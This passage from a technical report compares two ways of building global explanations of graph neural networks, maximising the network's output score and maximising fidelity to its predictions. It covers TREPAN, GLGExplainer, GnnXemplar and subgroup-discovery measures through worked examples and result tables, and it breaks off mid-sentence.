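The idea of maximising fidelity is older than graph neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) aimed to describe a trained network in a form that people can understand and that classifies inputs as the network does. On many problems, networks were more accurate than readable methods such as decision trees (series of tests that end in a class), so users had to choose between accuracy and readability. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates the network.

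An ordinary tree-building algorithm learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Each test splits the examples into smaller groups, so the algorithm chooses the tests near the bottom of the tree using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this because the network can label any input. It first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. Then, at each point in the tree, it generates extra inputs that would reach that point and labels them with the network, until it has at least 1,000 inputs for choosing the next test. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data.

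TREPAN also uses fidelity to decide where to add the next test. It expands the branch $n$ with the largest value of

$$\text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that receives 40% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them gets 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half gets 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. A test can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which would take an ordinary tree several tests to express. To keep the trees readable, Craven and Shavlik limited them to 15 tests.

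They measured fidelity on test examples kept out of training. The table also gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a decision tree from the true labels.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
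| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The copied trees were smaller and more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned from the data. On protein-coding DNA, they had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5.

The promoter result is odd because the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network it was supposed to copy. In a problem with two classes, the tree and the network disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The share of examples on which both are wrong is therefore (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of the examples, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes. The same calculation for heart disease gives about 90%. Someone looking for the network's errors would learn a lot from the heart-disease tree but little from the promoter tree, although both have a fidelity above 85%.

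TREPAN treats the network as a black box, so it works on any classifier whose inputs are rows of a table. A graph has no fixed columns to test, so researchers who wanted a similar method for GNNs first had to decide what their rules should be about.

### One graph per class

Output maximisers answered that by showing a graph. In *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (2022), Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues object to XGNN's assumption that a single graph can explain each class, which they call unrealistic for complex phenomena. Kamal and colleagues make the objection in the same words.

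This criticism is a little unfair if taken literally, because although XGNN's formula asks for one best graph, Yuan and colleagues ran it with several size limits and starting atoms and got several graphs for one class. But the objective does not reward a graph for covering molecules that earlier graphs missed, so ten runs may find the same pattern ten times. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) state the criticism more carefully in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, where they write that XGNN has no principled way to generate alternative explanations for a class.

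Suppose a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains a nitrogen atom bonded either to two oxygen atoms (NO₂) or to two hydrogen atoms (NH₂). No single pattern expresses this. A class expression can, provided that the logic includes "or" (⊔) and counting:

$$\text{Nitrogen} \sqcap (\geq 2\ \text{bond.Oxygen}\ \sqcup\ \geq 2\ \text{bond.Hydrogen})$$

No single pattern fully matches the network's classifications, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 molecules illustrates. The network classifies 400 of them as mutagenic, of which 300 contain only NO₂, 60 contain only NH₂, and 40 contain both. Of the other 600, 150 have nitrogen in some other arrangement.

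| Explanation | Wrongly covered | Missed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains NO₂ | 0 | 60 | 94% |
| Contains NO₂ and NH₂ | 0 | 360 | 64% |
| Contains nitrogen | 150 | 0 | 85% |
| Contains NO₂ or NH₂ | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A maximised graph could easily contain both groups if each raises the score. The reader would not be able to tell whether the network needs both groups or whether either one is enough, and that difference changes fidelity by 36 percentage points.

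Part of this objection concerns the form of the explanation. Köhler and Heindorf implemented a logic without "or", so their search could not return the full expression whichever score they used. The objective also matters, because adding NH₂ as an alternative can't raise the average class score above that of the better group alone. A method that maximises the output therefore never gains from an "or", whereas one that maximises fidelity gains whenever the alternative adds more members of the class than non-members. The gain may be small, though. In the example, leaving out NH₂ lowers fidelity by only 6 points, which a method that prefers short rules might well accept.

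Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also have some experimental evidence that one pattern isn't enough. Their method, DISCERN, looks for groups of neurons that are active together in graphs with the same answer, and collects up to ten per layer for each class. On a dataset of molecules labelled by mutagenicity, they removed the atoms associated with one group, and the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.582 on average, against 0.177 for the parts marked by the local method GNNExplainer. When they kept only those atoms, the probability still fell by 0.237, against 0.140 for GNNExplainer. They infer that one group isn't enough for a correct classification and that an explanation has to combine several. That may be right, but DISCERN's groups left out 73% of each graph on average, while GNNExplainer left out about half, and keeping less of a molecule would lower the probability anyway.

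### How GLGExplainer builds a formula

Azzolin and colleagues designed GLGExplainer to first discover patterns, which they call concepts, and then combine them with "and", "or" and "not".

GLGExplainer first uses a local explainer, PGExplainer, to weight every edge in a graph by its importance to the network's answer. It then discards the edges whose weights fall below a threshold. The remaining edges often form separate pieces, such as a house and a wheel, and each piece counts as one local explanation. For two of the three datasets, Azzolin and colleagues set the threshold by sorting the weights from high to low and cutting at the first drop of at least 40%. With weights of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20, this rule discards only the last edge.

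A small GNN then turns each piece into an embedding of ten numbers, so that pieces with a similar role end up close together. In the same space GLGExplainer learns a few reference points, called prototypes, one for each concept. For a piece with embedding $e$ and a prototype $p_i$, it computes

$$s_i = \log \frac{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. The value is large when the piece is close to the prototype and near zero when it is far away. A softmax over all the $s_i$ gives the probability that the piece belongs to each concept. With two prototypes at squared distances of 0.01 and 4, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.

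GLGExplainer then rounds, assigning the piece entirely to the most probable concept. Without rounding, the next stage could use the exact distances, which a logical formula cannot express. Azzolin and colleagues report that rounding more than doubled the fidelity of the formulas.

Each graph is now a list of the concepts it contains. A last small network, the E-LEN, takes this list and predicts the GNN's answer. It also produces a truth table of the combinations of concepts that go with each class, and the table becomes the formula. Apart from PGExplainer, which runs beforehand, all the parts learn together by minimising

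$$L = L_{surr} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

$$L_{surr} = -y(1-p)^{2} \log p - (1-y)\,p^{2} \log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the E-LEN's probability for the class, and $y$ is 1 if the GNN put the graph in that class and 0 otherwise. The loss doesn't use the true label, so training rewards agreement with the GNN even where the GNN is wrong. The squared factors shrink the loss most for graphs where the E-LEN already agrees closely with the GNN. If $y$ is 1, the factor is 0.01 for a graph with $p = 0.9$ and 0.25 for one with $p = 0.5$. The other two terms keep the concepts close to actual local explanations. $L_{R1}$ pulls each prototype towards at least one local explanation, and $L_{R2}$ pulls each local explanation towards at least one prototype.

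### What GLGExplainer found

Azzolin and colleagues measured fidelity on test graphs and averaged it over five runs.

| Dataset | Inputs | Question for the GNN | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 1,000 random graphs, most with a house, grid or wheel attached | Does the graph contain exactly two of the three motifs? | 0.96 |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | Is the molecule mutagenic? | 0.81 |
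| Hospital Interaction Network | 1,760 networks of contacts on a hospital ward | Is the person at the centre a doctor or a nurse? | 0.85 |

Azzolin and colleagues created BAMultiShapes to test logical combinations. One class contains graphs with exactly two of three motifs, a rule that requires an "or" over pairs of motifs. GLGExplainer's formula reproduces this rule, except that it also includes graphs with all three motifs. The researchers found that the GNN had misclassified every such graph in the training data, so GLGExplainer had copied the mistake, as a method that maximises fidelity should. However, the test set contains no graphs with all three motifs, so the test score of 0.96 doesn't measure this part of the formula, which the researchers confirmed only by looking at the training graphs.

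The formula for Mutagenicity is much simpler and classifies a molecule as mutagenic if it contains NO₂. This agrees with the chemistry, but its fidelity is 0.81, so it disagrees with the GNN on about one molecule in five. Azzolin and colleagues mention that compounds with three or more fused rings also tend to be more mutagenic. GLGExplainer had only two concepts here, NO₂ and everything else, so the formula could not have included rings even if the GNN relied on them.

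They chose the number of concepts by weighing fidelity against purity, which measures how far the pieces grouped under one concept are of the same kind. With two concepts on BAMultiShapes, validation fidelity was 0.93 but purity was 0.42, so the concepts mixed different motifs. Six concepts raised fidelity only to 0.95 but doubled purity to 0.84. Fidelity alone would have given them little reason to prefer the six-concept version, which is the one a person can read.

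The reported figures also depend on what is compared with the GNN. One version of the paper defines fidelity as the match between the formulas and the GNN. Elsewhere, Azzolin and colleagues define it as the match between the E-LEN and the GNN, but report the same numbers. The difference probably matters little, because rounding makes the two agree. A short version of the paper has higher figures, 0.99 for BAMultiShapes and 0.85 for Mutagenicity, but there Azzolin and colleagues discarded every graph that the GNN had misclassified. On the remaining graphs the GNN's answer is always the true label, so fidelity equals accuracy and the test can't show whether the formula copies the GNN's mistakes.

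### The comparison with XGNN

Azzolin and colleagues compared GLGExplainer's formulas with XGNN's graphs by eye because they saw no way to compute fidelity for XGNN, though they could have done so by reading each graph as a rule. Nearly all of XGNN's graphs had a class probability of around 1, yet most of them matched neither the planted motifs nor common knowledge about the subject. For the class of BAMultiShapes graphs that do not have exactly two motifs, XGNN found no graph with a probability of 0.5 or more.

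In that last failure, suitable graphs existed but XGNN's search didn't find any. Plain random graphs belong to the class, and the GNN correctly classified all of those in the training data. The published XGNN code is written for molecules, and Azzolin and colleagues made few changes for the other datasets, to avoid giving XGNN knowledge that GLGExplainer didn't have. A user willing to write suitable rewards might have got better graphs. The graphs with a probability near 1 are stronger evidence for their case, because XGNN did what it was built to do and the graphs still explained little.

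### Does GLGExplainer use both objectives?

PGExplainer selects parts of a graph by how they affect the network's prediction, and the rest of the pipeline then fits a formula to the network's predictions. One can argue that the pipeline therefore uses the network's output to choose the building blocks and fidelity to choose how to combine them.

The description is fair if "output" is taken loosely. But PGExplainer selects the part of a real graph that accounts for the network's existing prediction, rather than the parts with the highest possible class score. This is closer to masking fidelity, and no step in the pipeline constructs an input to raise the score.

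The dependence on a local explainer matters more in practice. If PGExplainer marks irrelevant edges, the concepts carry no information about the class and no formula can match the GNN. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the formula's fidelity to measure the quality of the local explanations. High fidelity would be evidence that they were good, but low fidelity could also come from poor clustering or too few concepts.

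Köhler and Heindorf raise a different problem with GLGExplainer, which decides whether a new graph contains a concept by using distances in an embedding space that people can't inspect. A reader has to judge from a picture of a typical house or NO₂ group whether the new graph has something similar enough. A computer can apply the formula exactly, but a person can only approximate it, so GLGExplainer falls short of the standard of applying the explanation by hand. Class expressions don't have this weakness, because a reader can check each condition directly.

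### Learning class expressions from a network's answers

Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021) had already learned class expressions from a GNN's predictions in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*. The molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic serve as positive examples for a program called DL-Learner, and the others serve as negative examples. DL-Learner then searches for expressions that separate the two sets, using a chemical ontology, which is a formal description of facts such as which structures count as rings. It searches once with the whole molecules and once with only the parts that GNNExplainer marked as important.

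DL-Learner maximises predictive accuracy, the share of examples that an expression classifies correctly. Since the GNN's answers define the correct classes, this is essentially fidelity as used elsewhere in this report, measured on the examples that DL-Learner learns from. Himmelhuber and colleagues used 530 molecules for learning and kept all 26 expressions with an accuracy above 50%. The accuracies are low. For the mutagenic class, they averaged 56% for expressions learned from whole molecules and 77% for those learned from the marked parts.

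The paper reserves the word "fidelity" for a third quantity, which is neither agreement with the network's answers nor masking fidelity:

$$\frac{\text{edges and atoms that the expression needs and GNNExplainer marked}}{\text{edges and atoms that the expression needs}}$$

For example, "contains a methyl group" needs the three bonds between a carbon atom and its hydrogen atoms. If GNNExplainer marked two of them, the value is 0.67. The averages are high, from 0.81 to 0.99 for the different kinds of expression. Himmelhuber and colleagues also found much lower values when the GNN was wrong than when it was right, with 0.66 against 0.96 for molecules classified as mutagenic and 0.44 against 0.82 for the rest. A low value could therefore warn that an individual prediction may be wrong.

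The measure is little help in judging whether an expression can predict the network's answer. "Contains hydrogen" has an average of 1.00, but hydrogen is hardly a useful test for whether a molecule is mutagenic. The measure also relies on GNNExplainer being right about what matters, as Himmelhuber and colleagues acknowledge.

They explain individual predictions by listing the expressions that apply to a given molecule. They don't join the expressions into one rule for a class, so there is no fidelity for the class as a whole. But DL-Learner can produce such a rule. When they used it as a classifier, as a baseline for the GNN, it returned "contains NO₂ or has three or more fused rings". This rule combines the two signs of mutagenicity that Azzolin and colleagues cite, using an "or" that a single graph can't express. Its accuracy was about 66%, against 78% for a GNN trained on the same data.

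### From motifs to rules in ordinary language

GraphTrail (2024), from a team that included two of GnnXemplar's developers, also builds logical rules over motifs to match a GNN's predictions. Like GLGExplainer, it explains the classification of whole graphs, and it only handles nodes with discrete labels such as atom types. *LogicXGNN* (2025) reran GraphTrail's published code and reports that the rules can vary between runs.

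Armgaan and colleagues built GnnXemplar for large networks of papers, products or people. Exact motifs rarely recur in these networks because the nodes often have numerical features, so GnnXemplar looks for repetition among the GNN's embeddings instead.

It begins by choosing representative nodes, called exemplars. Every training node $u$ has a list of its $k$ nearest neighbours, meaning the nodes with the closest embeddings among those in the same predicted class. An exemplar $v$ represents all the nodes that have $v$ on their lists, a set written $R(v)$. For a fixed number of exemplars, GnnXemplar looks for the set $A$ that maximises

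$$\Pi(A) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{v \in A} R(v)\big|}{|V_{tr}|}$$

where $V_{tr}$ is the set of training nodes. Finding the best set is too slow on large graphs, so GnnXemplar adds one exemplar at a time, always the one that represents the most nodes not yet represented. Suppose the first exemplar represents 40 nodes. A candidate that represents 35 nodes, 30 of them already represented, adds only 5. A candidate with 20 new nodes is the better choice, even though it represents fewer in total. Armgaan and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It also answers the complaint about XGNN directly, because it rewards each new exemplar for covering what the others left out.

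A large language model then writes one smaller rule per exemplar, and these together make up the rule for a class. For each exemplar, the model receives a sample of nodes that the exemplar represents and a sample that it doesn't, and writes a short Python program that should return "true" for the first group and "false" for the second. GnnXemplar runs the program, sends back the nodes on which the program didn't match the GNN, and prompts the model for a better version. This continues until the program is accurate enough on nodes held back for validation or a set number of rounds has passed. The language model also translates the program into English. For papers on neural networks in a citation dataset, the rule mentions citation links to other papers on neural networks and terms such as "backpropagation".

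GnnXemplar chooses exemplars to maximise coverage of the training nodes, then writes rules to maximise agreement with the GNN. Armgaan and colleagues found that its fidelity on test nodes ranged from 0.78 on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, to 0.93 on BA-Shapes.

They also adapted three older methods by treating the neighbourhood of each node as a separate graph. None scored above 0.56 on any dataset, and many scores were near 0.50, which is what a rule that matches nothing would get if half the test nodes belonged to the class. GLGExplainer found no formula on three datasets, ran out of memory on another three, and scored 0.22 and 0.30 on the remaining two. A score of 0.22 is suspiciously bad, since reversing every answer would give 0.78. The adaptation may not have suited GLGExplainer, and the comparison is better evidence that motif methods don't transfer to large networks than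 that they are poor at what they were designed for.

GnnXemplar's fidelity may overstate how well its rules explain the GNN, because the rules can refer to the classes that the GNN predicts for a node's neighbours. Where neighbours usually share a class, the rule "most of its neighbours are predicted to be in class $c$" could predict the GNN's output very well without explaining how the GNN classified any of those neighbours. A reader who wants to apply the rule by hand to a new node must also first get the GNN's predictions for its neighbours.

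Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 people to make five comparisons each between text explanations and pictures of subgraphs. Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, but only by 36 to 24 on the one question with a deliberately small and simple subgraph. However, they only said which form they preferred and did not have to predict what the GNN would do with a new node. Helping people make such predictions is the main benefit claimed for high-fidelity explanations, and the fidelity figures for TREPAN, GLGExplainer and GnnXemplar all come from computers applying the rules.

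## When the two objectives choose different explanations

The output score depends only on inputs that satisfy the explanation, so inputs in the class that don't satisfy it have no effect on the score. Each of these inputs lowers fidelity, however, so an explanation that misses nearly the whole class can have the highest output score but poor fidelity.

### Narrowing never lowers the average

Take an explanation $e$ and add a condition that divides the inputs satisfying it into two parts, $A$ and $B$. If $A$ holds a share $w$ of them, then

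$$\text{mean}(e) = w \cdot \text{mean}(A) + (1-w) \cdot \text{mean}(B)$$

When a condition splits a set of inputs in two, the average output over the whole set is a weighted mean of the averages over the two parts. The part with the higher average therefore scores at least as high as the whole, and strictly higher unless the two averages are equal. A search for the highest average can keep the better part, drop the other, and repeat until no available condition separates the remaining inputs. Each step may reduce coverage, but none lowers the score. Using the maximum instead of the average doesn't prevent this, because the part that contains the input with the highest output has the same maximum as the whole.

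Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, prove a similar result for subgroup discovery, a branch of data mining that looks for parts of a dataset where some outcome is unusual. They measure this by KL divergence, which is larger the more the outcome's distribution inside the subgroup differs from its overall distribution. If a subgroup mixes parts with different distributions, at least one part always has a higher divergence than the whole. Unlike a class score, KL divergence is also high when outcomes are unusually low, but maximising it favours small, uniform groups in the same way.

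The argument holds exactly only for a fixed pool of inputs. Köhler and Heindorf generate new graphs for every class expression, and a longer expression can produce graphs that the shorter one never would, so lengthening an expression can lower its average. Even so, their search keeps the additions that raise the score and ignores nodes that don't satisfy the expression.

### A worked example

The network and data in this example are invented for illustration. Each node has $a$ neighbours of type A and $b$ neighbours of type B. The class score is $3a + b - 0.5$, and the network predicts the class when the score is above 0. A GNN layer that adds up its messages could compute this. The dataset has 100 nodes:

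| Number of nodes | $a$ | $b$ | Class score | Network predicts the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |

Here are three possible explanations, with the output score averaged over the nodes that each one matches:

| Explanation | Nodes matched | Mean class score | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
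| $a \geq 3$ and $b \geq 1$ | 2 | 9.50 | 4% | 0.52 |
| $a \geq 1$ | 32 | 2.94 | 64% | 0.82 |
| $a \geq 1$ or $b \geq 1$ | 50 | 2.06 | 100% | 1.00 |

The two rankings are exactly reversed. None of the explanations matches a node outside the class, so the differences in fidelity come entirely from missed nodes.

Class probabilities give the same order with smaller gaps. If the only other class always has a score of 0, the mean probabilities are 1.00, 0.93 and 0.82. The maximum class score is 9.5 for all three explanations, so it can't rank them.

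A length penalty helps little, because a short explanation can be just as narrow as a long one. With a penalty of 0.5 per condition, the narrowest explanation still scores highest, at 8.5 against 2.44 and 1.06 for the other two. For "$a \geq 1$" to overtake it, the penalty would have to exceed 6.56 per condition. Even a penalty that large fails if the search can also use "$a \geq 3$", which picks out the same two nodes with a single condition. No penalty can put the explanation with perfect fidelity first, because "$a \geq 1$" is shorter and scores higher.

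### Why the rankings come apart

One cause is that several patterns are each sufficient for the class, as with NO₂ and NH₂. A single type B neighbour is enough for this network but scores only 0.5, so output maximisation leaves out nodes that have just one. Image networks also respond to several patterns for one class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found that the "grocery store" neuron of an image classifier responded to rows of produce, to a scene with a cashier, and to a shop front seen from the car park. They argue that searching for one high-scoring image tends to mix fragments of such different scenes.

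Repetition can also raise the score. Going from one type A neighbour to three raises it from 2.5 to 8.5, but the network gives the same answer in both cases, and fidelity changes only when the answer does. The same effect produced the five NO₂ groups in GNNInterpreter's mutagenic graph, and Nguyen and colleagues describe a version of it in images. When a search maximises the "ostrich" score, the gradient combines changes that strengthen the ostriches already in the picture with changes that draw pieces of new ones, which can produce several ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the duplication by updating the centre of the image more often than the edges.

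Rare extreme inputs affect an average score far more than they affect fidelity. In the example, two of the 100 nodes determine which explanation has the highest output score. Without them, "$a \geq 1$" would have the highest score, with a mean of 2.5. Fidelity gives each node a weight of one hundredth, whatever its score. Köhler and Heindorf likewise write that maximising the output identifies outliers, while fidelity describes the network's general behaviour.

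The gap widens when a method can construct inputs unlike the data. Nothing in the score formula prevents a generator from building a node with ten type A neighbours, which would score at least 29.5. The explanation "$a \geq 10$" matches none of the 100 nodes, so its fidelity is 0.50, the same as that of a rule that never applies.

Realism filters address this last cause but not the others. *GIN-Graph* discards any graph whose number of edges per node is more than three standard deviations from the class average. For the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG, this leaves graphs with about 0.99 to 1.25 edges per node. A similar filter in the example could rule out ten type A neighbours, but the two highest-scoring nodes come from the data. If the filter accepts them, the narrowest explanation still scores highest.

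### Would several examples be enough?

Output maximisation could address the problem of multiple patterns by producing several different high-scoring inputs. Suppose a generator returns one node with three type A neighbours and another with nine type B neighbours, both scoring 8.5. The reader learns that either type can produce the answer, which a single example might not have shown. But maximisation inflates the number of neighbours in each example, so the rule "$a \geq 3$ or $b \geq 9$" still matches only two nodes in the data, and its fidelity is still 0.52.

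Output maximisation doesn't produce diverse examples by itself, either. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which searches from different random images usually ended at the same picture. They therefore took the variety from the training data:

1. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters, based on the network's internal representation of each image.
2. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
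3. They started a separate search for a high-scoring image from each average.

For the bell pepper class, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. These improve on one muddled picture, but the researchers chose the number of clusters, and the method doesn't measure how much of the class the ten pictures together cover. The network can even classify a picture made for one class as another. For two of the "grocery store" pictures, the most probable classes were "custard apple" and "fig".

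When Armgaan and colleagues adapted GNNInterpreter to node classification, they joined all of its graphs for a class with "or" and used the result as a rule. On the three datasets where they could apply such rules, fidelity was 0.50, 0.50 and 0.47. A collection of high-scoring graphs may not make a good rule. However, the test required exact copies of the generated graphs, so we can't conclude from it that every such collection would fail.

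GnnXemplar, which chooses its examples for coverage, does much better. Replacing those examples with the same number of random nodes lowered fidelity, which is evidence that the way of choosing examples matters as well as their number. This result doesn't support output maximisation, though, because GnnXemplar never uses the output score to choose examples.

### Adding coverage to the score

Subgroup discovery offers a ready-made way to reward coverage. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes a family of measures that multiply a subgroup's size by how far it differs from the whole dataset. With average class scores, the measure is

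$$q(e) = m(e)^{\alpha} \cdot \big(\text{mean}(e) - \text{mean of all inputs}\big)$$

where $m(e)$ is the share of all inputs that $e$ matches, and $\alpha$ sets how much size counts. The usual choice is $\alpha = 1$. *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) uses the same product, apart from a rescaling and a floor at zero.

The mean class score of all 100 nodes in the example is 0.78, which gives these values:

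| Explanation | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \geq 3$ and $b \geq 1$ | **8.72** | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| $a \geq 1$ | 2.16 | **0.69** | 0.39 |
| $a \geq 1$ or $b \geq 1$ | 1.28 | 0.64 | **0.45** |

A different explanation scores highest in each column. The top explanation changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.50 and again at about 1.17, and the formula gives no basis for choosing the right value. The usual value rules out the explanation that matches only two nodes, but it still leaves out the 18 nodes whose only neighbour is of type B. Their score of 0.5 is enough for the network to put them in the class but is below the average of 0.78, so including them lowers $q$.

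Using the network's decision threshold as the baseline works better. With $\alpha = 1$ and a baseline of 0 instead of 0.78, the three values are 0.19, 0.94 and 1.03, in the same order as fidelity. Each matched node now raises the total if its score is positive and lowers it if negative, so the best possible explanation matches exactly the nodes in the class. For a network with more than two classes, the equivalent is the class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

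Yang and colleagues object to weighted measures in general because a single formula commits the user to one trade-off between size and difference. They also show that weighting can favour differences caused by noise. In a simulation, they compared an unusual subgroup that made up 8% of the data with an ordinary one that made up 15%. When the sample contained 30 members of the unusual subgroup, size-weighted KL divergence ranked the ordinary subgroup first more than 20% of the time.

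Their alternative is to set a minimum size and look for the most unusual subgroup that meets it. They assume that the data divides into regions, each with a single outcome distribution. Under this assumption, the best subgroup for any minimum size consists of whole regions plus, at most, part of one more. A similar approach works well in the example, where the explanation with the highest mean score is "$a \geq 1$ or $b \geq 1$" for any minimum from 33 to 50 nodes. A user could choose a sensible minimum by counting how many inputs the network puts in the class.

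This repair works only if the search can use "or". If it can only join "at least" conditions with "and", the only explanation that matches 33 nodes or more is the one with no conditions. That explanation matches everything and has a fidelity of 0.50, worse than the 0.52 of the explanation that output maximisation originally chose. Yang and colleagues also note that methods restricted to a single list of conditions joined by "and" will generally miss the best subgroup.

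A method can also build the "or" one piece at a time. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) describes the Patient Rule Induction Method, which trims the data to raise the average of what is left, stopping before less than a minimum share remains. It then removes that group and starts again on the rest. In the example, a simplified version with a minimum of 10% would find "$a \geq 1$" in the first round and "$b \geq 1$" in the second. Together they have a fidelity of 1.00, provided the search stops before a third round adds nodes outside the class.

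Some methods for GNNs already handle coverage explicitly. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, explain each class with a set of patterns and let the user set the minimum and maximum number of nodes the explanation covers. These limits count nodes within graphs, so they don't guarantee that a pattern applies to most of the graphs in a class. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports coverage alongside fidelity, which shows how much a single pattern would leave out. Its widest rule for BA-Shapes matches 280 of the 700 nodes, while the ten widest together match all of them.

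### When the two scores agree

With one more change, the coverage-weighted output score becomes fidelity. Replace the class score by $v(x)$, which is +1 if the network puts input $x$ in the class and −1 if it doesn't. For $N$ inputs drawn from the data,

$$m(e) \cdot \text{mean of } v \text{ over } e = \frac{\text{correctly covered} - \text{wrongly covered}}{N} = \text{Fidelity}(e) - \text{share of inputs outside the class}$$

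The last term is the same for every explanation, so ranking explanations by either side gives the same order. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.02, 0.32 and 0.50 for the three explanations. Adding 0.50, the fraction of nodes outside the class, gives their fidelities.

Every part of this recipe is necessary. Without the factor $m(e)$, all three explanations have a mean of 1, so the score can't distinguish them. With raw class scores in place of $v$, one very high score can offset several wrongly covered inputs. If the inputs come from a generator instead of the data, the formula measures the explanation's agreement with the network on generated inputs, which may be quite different from its fidelity on the dataset.

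The two objectives can also agree without any of these changes if one pattern is both necessary and sufficient for the class and nothing raises the score further. Suppose every node with a type A neighbour scored 2.5 and every other node scored −0.5. Then "$a \geq 1$" would have a fidelity of 1.00 and the highest possible mean. Narrower explanations could only tie with it, and a small penalty on the number of required neighbours would break the tie in its favour. But if the score grew with each extra type A neighbour, "$a \geq 3$" would have a higher mean, even though "$a \geq 1$" would still describe the class perfectly.

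## An experiment that tried both objectives on one graph network

Köhler and Heindorf explained the same graph network twice, once by maximising its output and once by maximising fidelity. They proposed output maximisation and used fidelity as the baseline, but concluded that the baseline gave better explanations. That conclusion is more credible than if they had set out to promote fidelity.

### The houses and the network

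They adapted BA-Shapes, an artificial dataset of houses attached to a random graph, by giving every node one of four types. The random part has 10,000 nodes, each added with three edges to existing nodes. Each of the 1,000 houses is attached to it by a single edge. The top node of a house is type A, the two middle nodes are type B, and the two bottom nodes are type C. The six edges within a house join the A node to both B nodes, the B nodes to each other, each B node to the C node below it, and the C nodes to each other. In the random part, 40% of the nodes are type D and 20% are each of the other types.

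The network classifies B nodes by whether they belong to a house, with about 2,000 nodes in each class. Every node has the same single feature, the number 1, so the network can use only the node types and the connections. It has two layers of GraphSAGE, a standard kind of GNN that can classify nodes in graphs it was not trained on. Its accuracy was 0.97.

### One search with two scores

The explanations are class expressions built from "and" (⊓) and "has a neighbour such that" (∃to). Conditions can be nested, so B ⊓ ∃to.(C ⊓ ∃to.C) describes a B node with a C neighbour that has a C neighbour of its own.

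Köhler and Heindorf looked for good expressions with a beam search, which keeps many candidates from round to round instead of only the best one. It works as follows:

1. The search starts with 10,000 random expressions of the form B ⊓ ∃to.X. Only four of these are different, because there are only four types.
2. It copies each expression and adds one condition to the copy. B ⊓ ∃to.A might become B ⊓ ∃to.A ⊓ ∃to.C, or B ⊓ ∃to.(A ⊓ ∃to.C).
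3. It scores the 20,000 candidates and keeps the best 10,000.
4. It repeats the second and third steps for ten rounds.

An expression starts with two node types and gains at most one per round, so it can contain at most 12.

To compute the output score, a program builds 100 graphs for each expression. It starts with a B node and adds the neighbours that the expression requires. For each required neighbour, it tries to reuse a suitable node already in the graph half the time. The network then computes the class score of the original B node in each graph. The search takes the average or maximum of the 100 scores and subtracts 0.5 for every node type in the expression. Ten rounds therefore require about ten million graphs.

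The fidelity search applies each expression to the nodes of a separate dataset, without building graphs, and counts how often the expression and the network agree. Köhler and Heindorf don't specify whether the length penalty also applied to this search. If it did, the penalty of 0.5 per node type would outweigh any difference in fidelity, which can't exceed 1.

### What each search found

The comparison includes a third measure, explanation accuracy, which neither search tried to maximise. It measures how well an expression matches the house, and it falls when the expression omits house nodes or includes parts that don't fit. For example, B ⊓ ∃to.(A ⊓ ∃to.C) accounts for a B node and the A node. Its C doesn't fit, because the A node of a house has no C neighbour, and the expression leaves out three house nodes. The accuracy is 2/(2 + 1 + 3), or 0.33.

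Köhler and Heindorf also wrote three correct descriptions of the house, from short to long. They measured fidelity on a test dataset and took the class score from the highest-scoring graph built for each expression.

| Expression | Class score | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output search, 1st | 12.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Output search, 2nd | 12.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Output search, 3rd | 11.89 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
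| Fidelity search, 1st | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fidelity search, 2nd | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fidelity search, 3rd | 2.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Correct description, short | −1.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Correct description, medium | 1.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Correct description, long | 2.35 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first expression from the fidelity search is

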